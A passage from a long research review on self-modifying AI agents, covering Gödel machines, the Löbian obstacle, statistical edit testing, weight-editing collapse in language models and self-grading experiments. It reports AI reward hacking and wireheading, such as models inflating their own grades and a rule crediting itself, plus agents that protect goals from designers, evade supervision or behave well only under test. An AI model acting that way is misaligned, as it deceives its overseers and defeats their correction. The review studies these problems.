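until this reaches the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), when there is nothing more to lose. With the numbers above, the agent can lose 0.1 at the first step, about 1 by step 23, and everything by step 45. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. If γ is 0.99 and the margin is still 1 per cent of the best total, the possible loss becomes total after about 460 steps.

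The same margin allows an edit that ruins the agent only in rare circumstances. If the edited version will fail completely after an observation that has a 1 per cent chance, the expected loss is about 0.09, still within the agent's margin of 0.1.

Designers often discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they would still like the agent to work at step 45. For them, these examples are failures, even though the agent did almost as well as possible by its own discounted standard. Tětek and colleagues agree that nothing has gone wrong if the discounted total is what people care about.

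A program that cannot edit itself could also contain a timer that makes it useless after 44 steps. Tětek and colleagues' comparison with agents that cannot self-modify therefore depends on those agents staying within the margin at every step, not just the first. Designers might be able to check this once for a fixed program, but an agent that edits itself keeps replacing the program they checked.

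The other three imperfections concern what the agent knows. Its utility function or its beliefs about the world may be slightly wrong, or it may discount the future too heavily. If the agent still optimises perfectly, self-modification does not make any of these errors grow. An agent with slightly wrong goals will not choose an edit that looks worse by those goals, so its later versions stay about as wrong as the first.

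Bounded losses can still be large. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step loses at most 0.2 out of 10. If its beliefs are wrong by up to one percentage point, it can lose about 1.7. Too much impatience can be much worse. If the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, it can lose about 87 out of 100 under the paper's formula. Such an agent could be nearly useless from the start, even if it never modified itself.

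When an agent has several of these faults, any error in optimisation makes exponential growth possible again. So by this model, designers who plan to let an agent edit itself should worry more about careless choices than about small errors in its goals. This conclusion assumes that the agent knows exactly what each edit does. The agent can safely be a little wrong about the world, but not about its edits. If the engineer-like program misjudges the effect of changing its weights, it will choose a worse policy than it meant to, which makes it an imperfect optimiser.

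Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case and do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this fast. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent, which excludes rollback. An agent that knew its own margin of error might edit itself less, but they point out that it could make the same sort of mistake when reasoning about its own errors.

### Learning what an edit does

Real programs usually have to find out what an edit does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* noted in 2017 that the theory covered edits with predictable consequences, but that researchers had mostly not studied agents that discover how an action changes them only after taking it. In its test of this case, an agent gets 50 points for taking a gold coin, which ends the episode, and 5 points for drinking a flask of whisky. The whisky makes the agent choose its actions at random 90 per cent of the time, so it takes much longer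 to reach the coin.

Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, has trouble avoiding the whisky for much the same reason as the ignorant agent. It learns which actions would be best if it could carry them out, and after drinking, the best plan is still to walk straight to the gold. Another algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the actions it actually takes, including its stumbles, so it comes to avoid the whisky.

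The gridworlds paper attributed this to a general difference between "off-policy" algorithms, which can learn about one way of acting while following another, and "on-policy" algorithms, which learn about the way they are acting. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this explanation is wrong. Sarsa estimates an action's value partly from the next action. When something interferes, "the next action" could mean the one Sarsa's policy chose or the one it executed. If Sarsa uses the chosen action, it ignores the interference as Q-learning does, although it is still on-policy. If it uses the executed action, it takes the interference into account.

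A learner that ignores interference with its actions has no incentive to disable its off switch or hide from a supervisor who might override it, but it also fails to notice and avoid damage to itself. A learner that notices damage may also learn to evade supervision. The same problem is clearer in Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which protects its goals from both accidents and its designers.

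*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of the gridworlds without training them on the tasks. All four scored close to the maximum on the whisky gridworld, although they often failed where the reward they saw differed from the one the designers intended. A good score doesn't prove that the models predicted how the whisky would affect them. The test also has only one edit with one visible effect, whereas a change to a model's weights can have many effects that appear only later.

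It is also unclear which of the three agents a trained system resembles. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the conditions for goal preservation: the agent must evaluate future scenarios with its current utility function, predict how an edit will affect its later policy, and have a reward function that does not favour the edit. Model-free learners, which learn the value of actions without predicting their outcomes, fail the first condition. A network trained to maximise reward may not judge edits by any utility function.

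Trained systems also don't reliably do what is optimal for them. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents learned to wirehead in two tasks even though solving the tasks would have earned them more. A theorem about optimal agents would have predicted that they would solve the tasks.

Some recent theory studies agents that learn from examples instead of agents that choose perfectly. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask whether such an agent can still learn after it edits itself. Roughly, a task is learnable if enough examples will probably lead the agent to a rule close to the best one available. They prove that a task stays learnable, whatever the source of the examples, only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything the agent could edit itself into. Capacity is the variety of patterns the agent's rules can fit. Without a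 limit, edits that are rational by the agent's own utility can make a learnable task unlearnable, because an agent flexible enough to fit any set of examples may learn nothing general from them. Their safeguard accepts an edit only if it improves performance on validation data and keeps capacity under a cap. An agent that keeps improving may eventually need more capacity than the cap allows.

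## Demanding proof before every edit

An agent could require proof that an edit is worthwhile before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a theoretical design for such an agent, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. Everitt and colleagues assumed that their agents already know what every edit does, but a Gödel machine has to work this out with limited time and memory.

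### How a Gödel machine decides

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One interacts with the outside world and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs about how the machine should change itself. The machine's goal is to maximize a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements taken as true without proof. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory. Environment axioms describe how the world may respond to the machine's actions, and can specify only a range of possible probability distributions. Other axioms set out the utility function, how much computing time instructions take, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the machine's own starting code.

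The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. The programs can extend a proof only in ways that keep it valid, such as quoting an axiom or applying a rule of logic to earlier lines. In each round, the searcher doubles the total time and divides it among the programs according to probabilities fixed at the start. This search can be very slow. If the right program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof and has a probability of one in a million, it will finish only after the searcher has run for at least a billion steps.

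The proof must show that running a particular piece of rewriting code at a particular moment leads to higher utility than leaving the machine as it is. When the proof searcher finds such a proof, it checks that the moment has not passed, waits for it, and hands control to the new code. That code may overwrite any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves itself as it is, it continues to search for other edits. Suppose switching today has an expected utility of 50, but waiting has an expected utility of 60 because the searcher will probably find a better edit tomorrow. The machine can't prove that it should switch today, so it waits. Schmidhuber calls any edit that passes "globally optimal", but he means only that switching is better than waiting for whatever else the same searcher might find. A better searcher might have found a much better edit.

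### What the proof covers

People often asked Schmidhuber what prevents the second or third edit from being destructive, since the first may replace the proof searcher. He answers that utility covers the machine's whole future, so a proof that the first edit is useful must account for every later edit it leads to. The machine can also change its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to the current one, so it resists goal change as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does.

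Like that agent, it can still wirehead by tampering with its inputs, if it can prove that this will raise its total reward. Schmidhuber mentions environments where a machine gets the most reward by repeatedly activating its pleasure centre. In such an environment, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because it no longer needs that software.

A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from the axioms. Suppose the hardware axioms state that memory never changes unless an instruction changes it. The machine could then prove that deleting its error-checking code saves time and does no harm. The proof would be valid, but without that code, the first stray electrical fault could destroy the machine.

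Contradictory axioms are worse, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the machine should overwrite itself with zeros. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the machine also records observations as theorems, so an axiom that predicts something with certainty can produce a contradiction if the prediction fails. Because real hardware makes errors, Schmidhuber suggests describing it in terms of probabilities, since an unlikely observation does not contradict a probabilistic prediction. This helps with the errors that the writer of the axioms anticipated. Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an agent that relies on proof must still assume some prior distribution over environments.

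The machine will also miss good edits because it can't prove they are useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would run out of time before proving many of the provable ones. People often act on good evidence without a proof, and most engineering depends on it. This weakens Schmidhuber's argument that the missed edits should not worry us because, if an edit has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either".

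### Trusting a successor

Suppose the malaria program may do only what it can prove will not spoil the laboratory's samples. It plans to hand over to a faster version of itself, which follows the same rule and uses the same proof system, T. The old version can prove that the new one will move a tray only after finding a proof in T that the move is safe. But to predict which trays the new version will move, the old one would have to do all of the new version's computation in advance. To prove that the handover is safe, it therefore needs the general principle that any move T proves safe is safe.

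The old version relies on T all the time, but it cannot use T to prove that everything T proves is true. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system like T can establish "if T proves this statement, it is true" only for statements that T can prove anyway. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". The old version would therefore have to prove each of the new version's moves safe beforehand, which defeats the purpose of building a faster one.

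Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They were studying agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve further similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, the underlying question is how the original agent can trust its descendants to keep goals similar to its own.

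The obstacle also affects an agent that edits itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering a change to its source code can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound. This seems to be a problem for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber says it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is a good idea, and to prove that in general, the machine would have to trust its own proof system. His theorem applies once the machine has a proof, but it doesn't show that the machine can find one.

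A program can get around the obstacle if its old version uses a stronger system than its new one. If T is extended with an axiom stating that T can be trusted, a program using the extended system can trust T, although it still can't trust the extended system. (If the axiom covered the whole extended system, including itself, the system could prove anything.) A program that starts with ten such axioms stacked on T can approve ten generations, each with a weaker system than its parent, and then has to stop. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical methods of avoiding the obstacle, but they say these only partially address the underlying puzzles.

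*Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes letting the successor think but not act, so that its predecessor judges its proposed actions one at a time. For a self-editing machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves in this way, and offers two logics that remain consistent.

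Limited computing power doesn't by itself remove the problem. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

Giving up certainty looks more promising. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch some first results of that kind. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* says a method of estimating from incomplete arguments could plausibly trust itself, because it can withdraw a conclusion when a better argument appears.

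Work on actual proof software has moved slowly. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on making HOL, a theorem-proving program, reason about its own proofs. Open Philanthropy also published a reply to the reviewers, which describes the follow-up project as "slow going".

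### Why long chains need an error budget

An agent that accepts edits without being certain they are safe has to consider how the risks accumulate. If each edit has an independent 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving n edits is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 per cent for 100 edits and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 edits, it would need to reduce the risk of each one to about 1 in 100,000.

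An agent can divide its acceptable risk, ε, equally among its edits only if it knows how many it will make. If it doesn't know, it can allow a risk of ε/2 for the first edit, ε/4 for the second, ε/8 for the third, and so on. The allowances add up to less than ε however many edits it makes. The risks need not be independent, as long as each edit's risk, given everything that has happened so far, stays within its allowance.

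These allowances shrink very fast. If ε is 1 per cent, the tenth edit may carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000 and the twentieth about 1 in 100 million. A gentler schedule gives edit number k an allowance of

ε / [k(k + 1)]

which means ε/2, ε/6, ε/12 and so on. These also add up to no more than ε, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), and all but the first term cancel. Under this schedule, the twentieth edit may carry a risk of 1 in 42,000. The agent still has to satisfy itself that each edit meets its allowance, and the later ones need stronger and stronger evidence.

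### Statistics in place of proof

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025; since substantially revised) combines an error budget with ordinary statistical tests. The system proposes an edit and screens it on development data. It then freezes the old and new versions, reserves the next allowance from the error budget, and compares the two versions on fresh examples. It adopts the new version only if the evidence is strong enough for that allowance. A failed attempt also uses up its allowance, so the system can't keep repeating a test until an edit passes by chance.

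In one of their tests, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of it on the new version in every comparison. If the new version is no better than the old, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. An edit with an allowance of 2.5 per cent therefore passes if the stake reaches 40. With a total budget of 5 per cent and the gentler schedule, the stake has to reach 2,200 on the tenth attempt. The system can check the stake any number of times without weakening the guarantee.

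Wu and colleagues prove that if every test is valid and the allowances stay within the budget, the chance of ever adopting an edit that fails to improve the chosen score is at most the budget. The guarantee requires that edits cannot touch a protected layer containing the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget. Lenat adopted a similar arrangement after H59 began crediting itself with other rules' discoveries. A Gödel machine, by contrast, has no protected layer and may rewrite any part of itself.

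They also give a number of comparisons that is enough for a simple test with a fixed sample size:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true average gain, α is the allowance, β is the chance of missing a real improvement, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the edit raises the score by one percentage point, the test must have a 90 per cent chance of detecting this gain, and the total budget is 5 per cent. The first attempt needs about 236,000 comparisons. The thousandth needs about 630,000 under the gentler schedule, but over 15 million if each allowance is half the previous one. A better test may need fewer comparisons. Halving the gain quadruples the number needed, so for a system that is running out of large improvements, the small size of the gains may add more comparisons than the strictness of the budget does.

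In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had a system estimate areas under curves by a standard method and let it change how finely it divided them. They ran it 2,000 times, for 40 rounds each. When the system adopted every edit that passed a quick screening, 76.5 per cent of the runs included at least one useless or harmful edit. The full procedure adopted none and ended with a slightly higher success rate, 77.7 per cent against 75.8, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each edit at an ordinary 5 per cent level, without a shared budget, also let through no such edits and needed fewer comparisons than the full procedure.

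In simulations with invented gains and losses, 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs with the budget included an edit that was not an improvement, compared with 3 to 4 per cent of runs with ordinary tests. But almost all the errors the budget prevented were edits that made no difference. The budgeted system also missed more real improvements and ended with lower utility in all four settings. For a fairly weak improvement, the chance of passing fell from about 29 per cent at the ordinary level to under 5 per cent at the level set for the tenth attempt.

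Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier and let a simple procedure propose changes to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step alters the weights. The first change raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and the system adopted it. The second raised accuracy by 0.4 points on the development data but not on the fresh test, and the system rejected it. This shows that the system can run on a real network, but two decisions are too few to establish how often it would make mistakes. Wu and colleagues now describe their earlier, longer experiments as exploratory, because the records do not show that the accepted changes passed valid tests.

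They also identify a limit on how long such a system can keep improving. If no single test can produce evidence stronger than 1,000 to 1, even an excellent edit's chance of passing is at most 1,000 times its allowance. With a total budget of 5 per cent, the system will accept at most 50 edits on average, however many it proposes. To keep improving indefinitely under a fixed budget, it would have to keep collecting more evidence for each edit or find a valid way to share evidence between tests.

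*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Biswa Sengupta, 2026) applies the method to a language model that edits its own harness, the program that supplies its tasks and tools. The weights stay fixed, and the model can change three things, including how many steps it may take. The guarantee is weaker here because the model may learn to propose edits that exploit whatever error the tests still allow, and because an adopted edit changes the conditions under which the system judges it. Sengupta corrects for this change but does not claim to prove that the combined system is safe.

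### Whether the standard is too strict

Standards like these could easily reject nearly every useful edit. The engineer-like program might prove that its faster log-reading script gives the same answers as the old one. But nobody knows how to write axioms for how changing several billion weights will affect a network's behaviour. A better theorem prover would speed up the search for a proof but wouldn't supply those axioms. Hibbard observes that AI's recent successes came after researchers turned from logic to statistical learning. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* replaces proof with the benchmark scores of an agent's descendants.

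Testing alone, however, misses silent failures. If an edited program completes 10,000 random trials without a fault, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.03 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Over a million tasks, that would mean about 300 failures. A program that deliberately behaves well during tests is even harder to catch. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving Yudkowsky's billion upgrades in a row, an agent would need a risk of about 1 in 100 billion per upgrade, a level too low for ordinary testing to establish. A proof can cover every input that its axioms describe, including those that nobody thought to test.

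This is a good argument for requiring proof when someone can state what needs proving. It is much weaker for edits to a network's weights, because proving that an edit preserves the agent's goals would require a formal description of those goals. If the axioms cover only a test score, an edit that raises the score but changes the goals can meet a proof requirement as easily as it can pass a statistical test.

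Proof may be most useful for narrower claims. The program's owners could try to prove that no edit can alter the evaluator or delete the backup, and use tests for everything else. The program could still make a terrible change to its weights, but once the owners noticed, they could restore the backup.

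## Language models whose weights are edited or that grade themselves

Nobody can yet prove what a change to several billion weights will do, but researchers have made many such changes to language models and measured the results. Some of the models stopped producing usable text, the closest measured equivalent of catatonia. Others were trained on rewards based on their own judgments of their work, and some of these ended up with high rewards for bad answers, much as a wireheaded agent would. People designed all of these experiments, and most of the models had between 1 billion and 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems have.

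### Writing a fact into the weights

To update a language model after a country elects a new president, its owners can retrain it, which is expensive, or change a few of its weights directly. Locate-then-edit methods take the second approach, relying on evidence that a model's recall of a fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, depends heavily on a small number of layers. In each of these layers, one matrix (a grid of weights) works a bit like a lookup table. It takes in a list of numbers representing the subject, called the key, and outputs another list, called the value, which carries information about the subject to the rest of the network.

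Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the usual procedure. The editing program gives the model a prompt such as "The president of the United States is" and records the key at the last word of the subject. It then searches for a value that would make the model likely to continue with the new name. Finally, it changes the matrix W so that the old key, k₁, retrieves the new value, v₁. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the simplest version of that change:

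Δ = (v₁ − W k₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀ k₁)

The part in brackets is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the matrix gives now. The rest of the formula adds the whole gap to the value for k₁ and part of it to the value for every other key that overlaps with k₁. If another fact's key overlaps by 5 per cent, one edit shifts that fact's value by 5 per cent of the gap, which probably does no harm. After 1,000 edits with the same gap and the same overlap, the total shift would be about 1.6 times the gap if the shifts pointed in random directions, and 50 times the gap if they all pointed the same way. These numbers are invented to illustrate how edits that each look harmless can do damage together.

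### When one edit is enough

Even a single edit can damage a language model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used a locate-then-edit method called ROME to give GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. Afterwards, GPT-J could not write coherent text.

Yang and colleagues then applied edits from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements for testing such methods, each to a fresh copy of the model. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text, and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. Most edits did little damage, but 85 caused GPT-J to collapse, 77 the older GPT-2-XL, and 21 Llama 2 7B. The worst edit raised Llama's perplexity from 37 to 7,751. It also cut how often the model could supply the last word of a passage from 68 per cent to almost never,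 and the edited model did about as well as chance on questions with two possible answers.

The harmful edits shared few features that a person would have thought dangerous. For the two older models, the subject was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt. For Llama, it was usually a name ending in a full stop, as in the false claim that Clint Murchison, Jr. came from Lyon instead of Dallas. Yang and colleagues found that the edited layer changed far more in a collapsed model than in a healthy one, but they did not establish why these facts caused such large changes or propose a fix.

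The checks researchers used at the time could miss a collapse completely. One edit was meant to make GPT-2-XL name Microsoft, not Apple, as the maker of a product called Motion. Afterward, the model got a perfect score on a test of whether its answers to unrelated questions had stayed the same, yet its perplexity was above 6,000. After another edit, meant to place Vanderbilt University in Toronto, the model scored zero on the same test, but its perplexity had not changed. Measuring perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences would have revealed the collapse that the test missed.

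Yang and colleagues also applied 107 of the harmful edits in a row to three models, using four editing methods. In nearly every combination, the model collapsed within 60 edits. MEMIT, a method related to ROME that spreads each change over several layers, did not make GPT-2-XL collapse, but only 23 of the 107 edits took effect. By contrast, 107 ordinary edits with ROME barely affected Llama's abilities.

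### Thousands of edits in a row

Later methods are designed to preserve the model's existing knowledge. *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced one that restricts the directions in which an edit can act. Before the first edit, the method takes the keys of a sample of facts to preserve and computes which directions those keys don't use. (If each of these keys were a list of three numbers ending in zero, an edit could safely respond to the third number alone.) An edit of any size confined to the unused directions leaves the sampled facts unchanged. The guarantee does not cover facts outside the sample, and each new edit leaves less unused space for later ones.

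Suresh and Hariharan independently repeated the original work and extended it to more edits. After 2,000 edits, applied 100 at a time, Llama 3 8B assigned the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 99 per cent of cases, matching the original result. The method kept working up to about 3,000 edits. By 5,000, all four models in the longer test favoured the new fact only about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. By 10,000, Llama 3 8B's score on a broad test of knowledge had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. It had also become worse at telling dangerous requests, which it should refuse, from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

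GPT-J scored 98 per cent again after 10,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether it had really recovered. The method hardly worked on two other models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, perhaps because their layers are built differently. Even after 2,000 edits, when the scores were excellent, the edited models wrote incoherent text. A fault in the published software seemed to explain part of this, but working around it improved only the text from the unedited models. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the software or the editing is to blame. The main scores compare the probabilities of two answers and never require the model to write a sentence, so if the editing is to blame, they did not detect something very like catatonia.

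Liu and colleagues set a harder test, applying 10,000 edits one at a time. AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 edits. This is a much worse result than in the reproduction, which applied facts 100 at a time and so needed only 50 changes to the weights for 5,000 facts.

They explain the failures by how far the weights can drift. With an editor that ignores earlier edits, the maximum drift grows in proportion to the number of edits. With one that protects earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, it grows with the logarithm of that number. Liu and colleagues propose a third kind of editor, whose maximum drift has a fixed limit. At 10,000 edits, the logarithmic limit is about ten times the fixed one. After each new fact, the proposed editor calculates the weights that would have resulted from applying every fact so far to the original model at once. It doesn't need to store all the facts,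 because a single running matrix summarises their keys.

These limits assume that the gaps the editor must close stay below some maximum size. Liu and colleagues note that this assumption can fail near a collapse, because the keys and gaps can grow along with the weights. Damage can then compound, since larger weights call for larger corrections, which make the weights larger still. One editor that protects earlier edits worked well for thousands of steps before the weights grew dramatically at around step 6,000.

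Their own editor held up much better. The table gives its results on Qwen3-8B with CounterFact edits.

| | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that succeed | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Edits that also work when someone rephrases the prompt | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Answers about related subjects that stay the same | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Accuracy on a broad knowledge test | 72.5% | 70.5% |

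The model kept its general abilities, but the scores in the third row are poor from the start. CounterFact tests an edit's side effects with questions about closely related subjects, and the model's answers to most of them changed. An owner who checked only general ability would think the editing had gone very well.

A series of edits exactly matches editing everything at once only if the editor takes its keys and gaps from the original weights, which requires keeping an unedited copy. The edits to one layer must also not affect the edits to another, and rounding errors can build up over a long series. Liu and colleagues report that the method still performs well when the layers do interact.

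Other recent methods have lasted even longer, or have failed sooner on different material. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to damage in a few dominant directions of the original weight matrices, on which general abilities seem to depend. Protecting those directions preserved much of the models' general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) presents MOSE, a method that kept the general abilities of Llama 3 8B steady through a series of short factual edits. But when *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE and two other methods on passages of free text, with a different model, all three collapsed within 100 to 200 edits. *ManiEdit*'s own method stayed within 1 or 2 per cent of the original accuracy for all 500 edits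 in the test, but nobody yet knows how long it would last beyond that.

The collapses of 2024 were not inevitable, and a good editing method can now make thousands of changes to a small model without ruining it. But the researchers knew a great deal about what they were changing. They used research to choose particular layers, calculated each change, and often had a sample of old knowledge to protect. The engineer-like program that alters some weights to see what happens has none of these advantages. On the other hand, a factual edit forces a specific and sometimes large change in behaviour, while a tiny random change to the weights might have no noticeable effect. We therefore cannot use the failure rates in these experiments to work out the chance of catatonia from a blind self-edit.

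The word "catatonia" also fits only in its broad sense. A collapsed language model still runs and produces words, but the words are useless.

### A model that writes its own training material

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave models a larger role in changing themselves. In their system, SEAL, a model writes the text it will be trained on and sometimes the training settings. They call this output a "self-edit", so the term refers to the model's instructions, not the resulting change in its weights.

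One experiment tested whether a model with 7 billion weights could absorb a short passage well enough to answer questions about it later without seeing it. An inner loop makes and tests the updates:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. An ordinary training program updates the model's weights using that list.
3. The updated version answers questions about the passage from memory.

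An outer loop then trains the model to write better lists. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five lists, and Zweiger and colleagues tried each list in three separate training runs. They kept the list that led to the best answers and trained the model to write more like it. One round took 750 trial updates and about six hours on two powerful processors. They had first tried more standard reinforcement-learning methods, but training was unstable.

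Before any update, the model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5 per cent. Adding the model's own lists brought it to 39.7 per cent, and two rounds of the outer loop brought it to 47.0 per cent. Lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent. When the researchers trained the model on 200 passages together, SEAL reached 43.8 per cent, ahead of the alternatives. Further rounds of the outer loop added less and less. Part of the gain came from longer, more detailed lists, and asking the model for longer lists also helped.

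In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose from a set of options for training itself on visual puzzles. The options included adding rotated or flipped copies of the examples and setting how fast and how long to train. The researchers gave it eight new puzzles and five attempts at configuring its training for each. After it had learned from 11 other puzzles, its settings led to a correct answer in 29 of the 40 attempts, compared with 8 of 40 without that practice. But Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training, and the model solved all of them when people chose the settings.

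In these tests, each update starts from the same model, so a bad update cannot affect the next one. Zweiger and colleagues also let the changes accumulate, updating the model on a series of passages one at a time and retesting it on all the earlier passages after each update. Its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined, although it did not collapse completely over the eight updates. They had not trained the model to retain what it learned, and they suggest penalising updates that harm earlier knowledge or adopting AlphaEdit's restrictions. The test measured only memory of the passages, so it does not show what happened to the model's other abilities.

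SEAL is closer to a self-editing agent than the factual editors are, but people still control the important steps. The researchers' program carries out the training, and people wrote the questions used to test whether it worked. The model does not decide whether to update itself or which update to keep. It chooses what to learn from rather than which weights to change, so it can rely on its understanding of the passage even though it cannot read its own weights.

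One limit of SEAL is that it needs questions about each passage, and most text comes without any. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. This would let the system learn from much more material but also give the model some control over its own evaluation. A model that learned to write easy questions could appear to improve without learning more from the passages.

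### A model that sets its own grade

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting, tests what happens when a model controls its reward completely. The paper first sets out conditions under which cheating is the best policy: rewards run from 0 to 1, an action that always earns 1 whatever the quality of the work is always available, and honest work earns on average at most some amount r below 1.

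If γ is the discount factor, an agent that cheats at every step collects 1/(1 − γ) in total, the highest total possible. An agent that works honestly for one step, for an average reward of r, and then does as well as it can collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r for any γ, so an agent that averages 0.8 for honest work gives up at least 0.2 each time it does any. Like the earlier theorems on wireheading, this result assumes an agent that chooses perfectly.

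To find out whether real models would learn to cheat, Africa and Ting trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news stories in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In one version, the model's reward was based on its true score. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The last two versions used the same prompts, so comparing them shows what control over the reward adds to the usual tendency to overrate one's own work.

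Summarising gave the clearest result. When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. When the reward was based on the true score, the true score reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it was not, so more than half of it was present without any incentive to cheat. Some of that 0.55 may come from the scoring method, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words.

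Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that models turn to manipulation sooner on ambiguous tasks because the expected reward for honest work is lower. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of the sums right, so manipulation did not always replace the work. When grades were separate from rewards, inflation was close to zero or negative for both arithmetic and film reviews.

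"Wireheading" describes the outcome well, as it did when Eurisko's rule H59 gave itself undeserved credit. But the models did not have to tamper with anything, since the researchers had asked them for a numerical grade and connected it to the reward. There is also no sign that the models planned to inflate their grades. They produced a range of grades, and the high ones became more common because the training program reinforced them. A model that rewrote its own reward code would be closer to the wireheading in the formal theories.

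Africa and Ting note that they used only two fairly small models, three tasks and a very simple form of manipulation. More capable models might not inflate their grades, or might do so less obviously. They also warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it might still inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it.

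### Training on the majority's answer

A model can grade itself by answering the same question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a math language model with 7 billion weights this way. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Solutions that reached the most common answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The training program then adjusted the weights to make rewarded solutions more likely, and the process repeated with new solutions.

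At first, this worked well. On two of the three sets of training problems, the model did about as well as one trained on the true answers, and at its best it roughly doubled its original accuracy on separate competition problems. On the third and hardest set, it kept pace for several hundred training steps, peaked between steps 400 and 600, and then got much worse, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. Longer training on one of the easier sets also led to a collapse.

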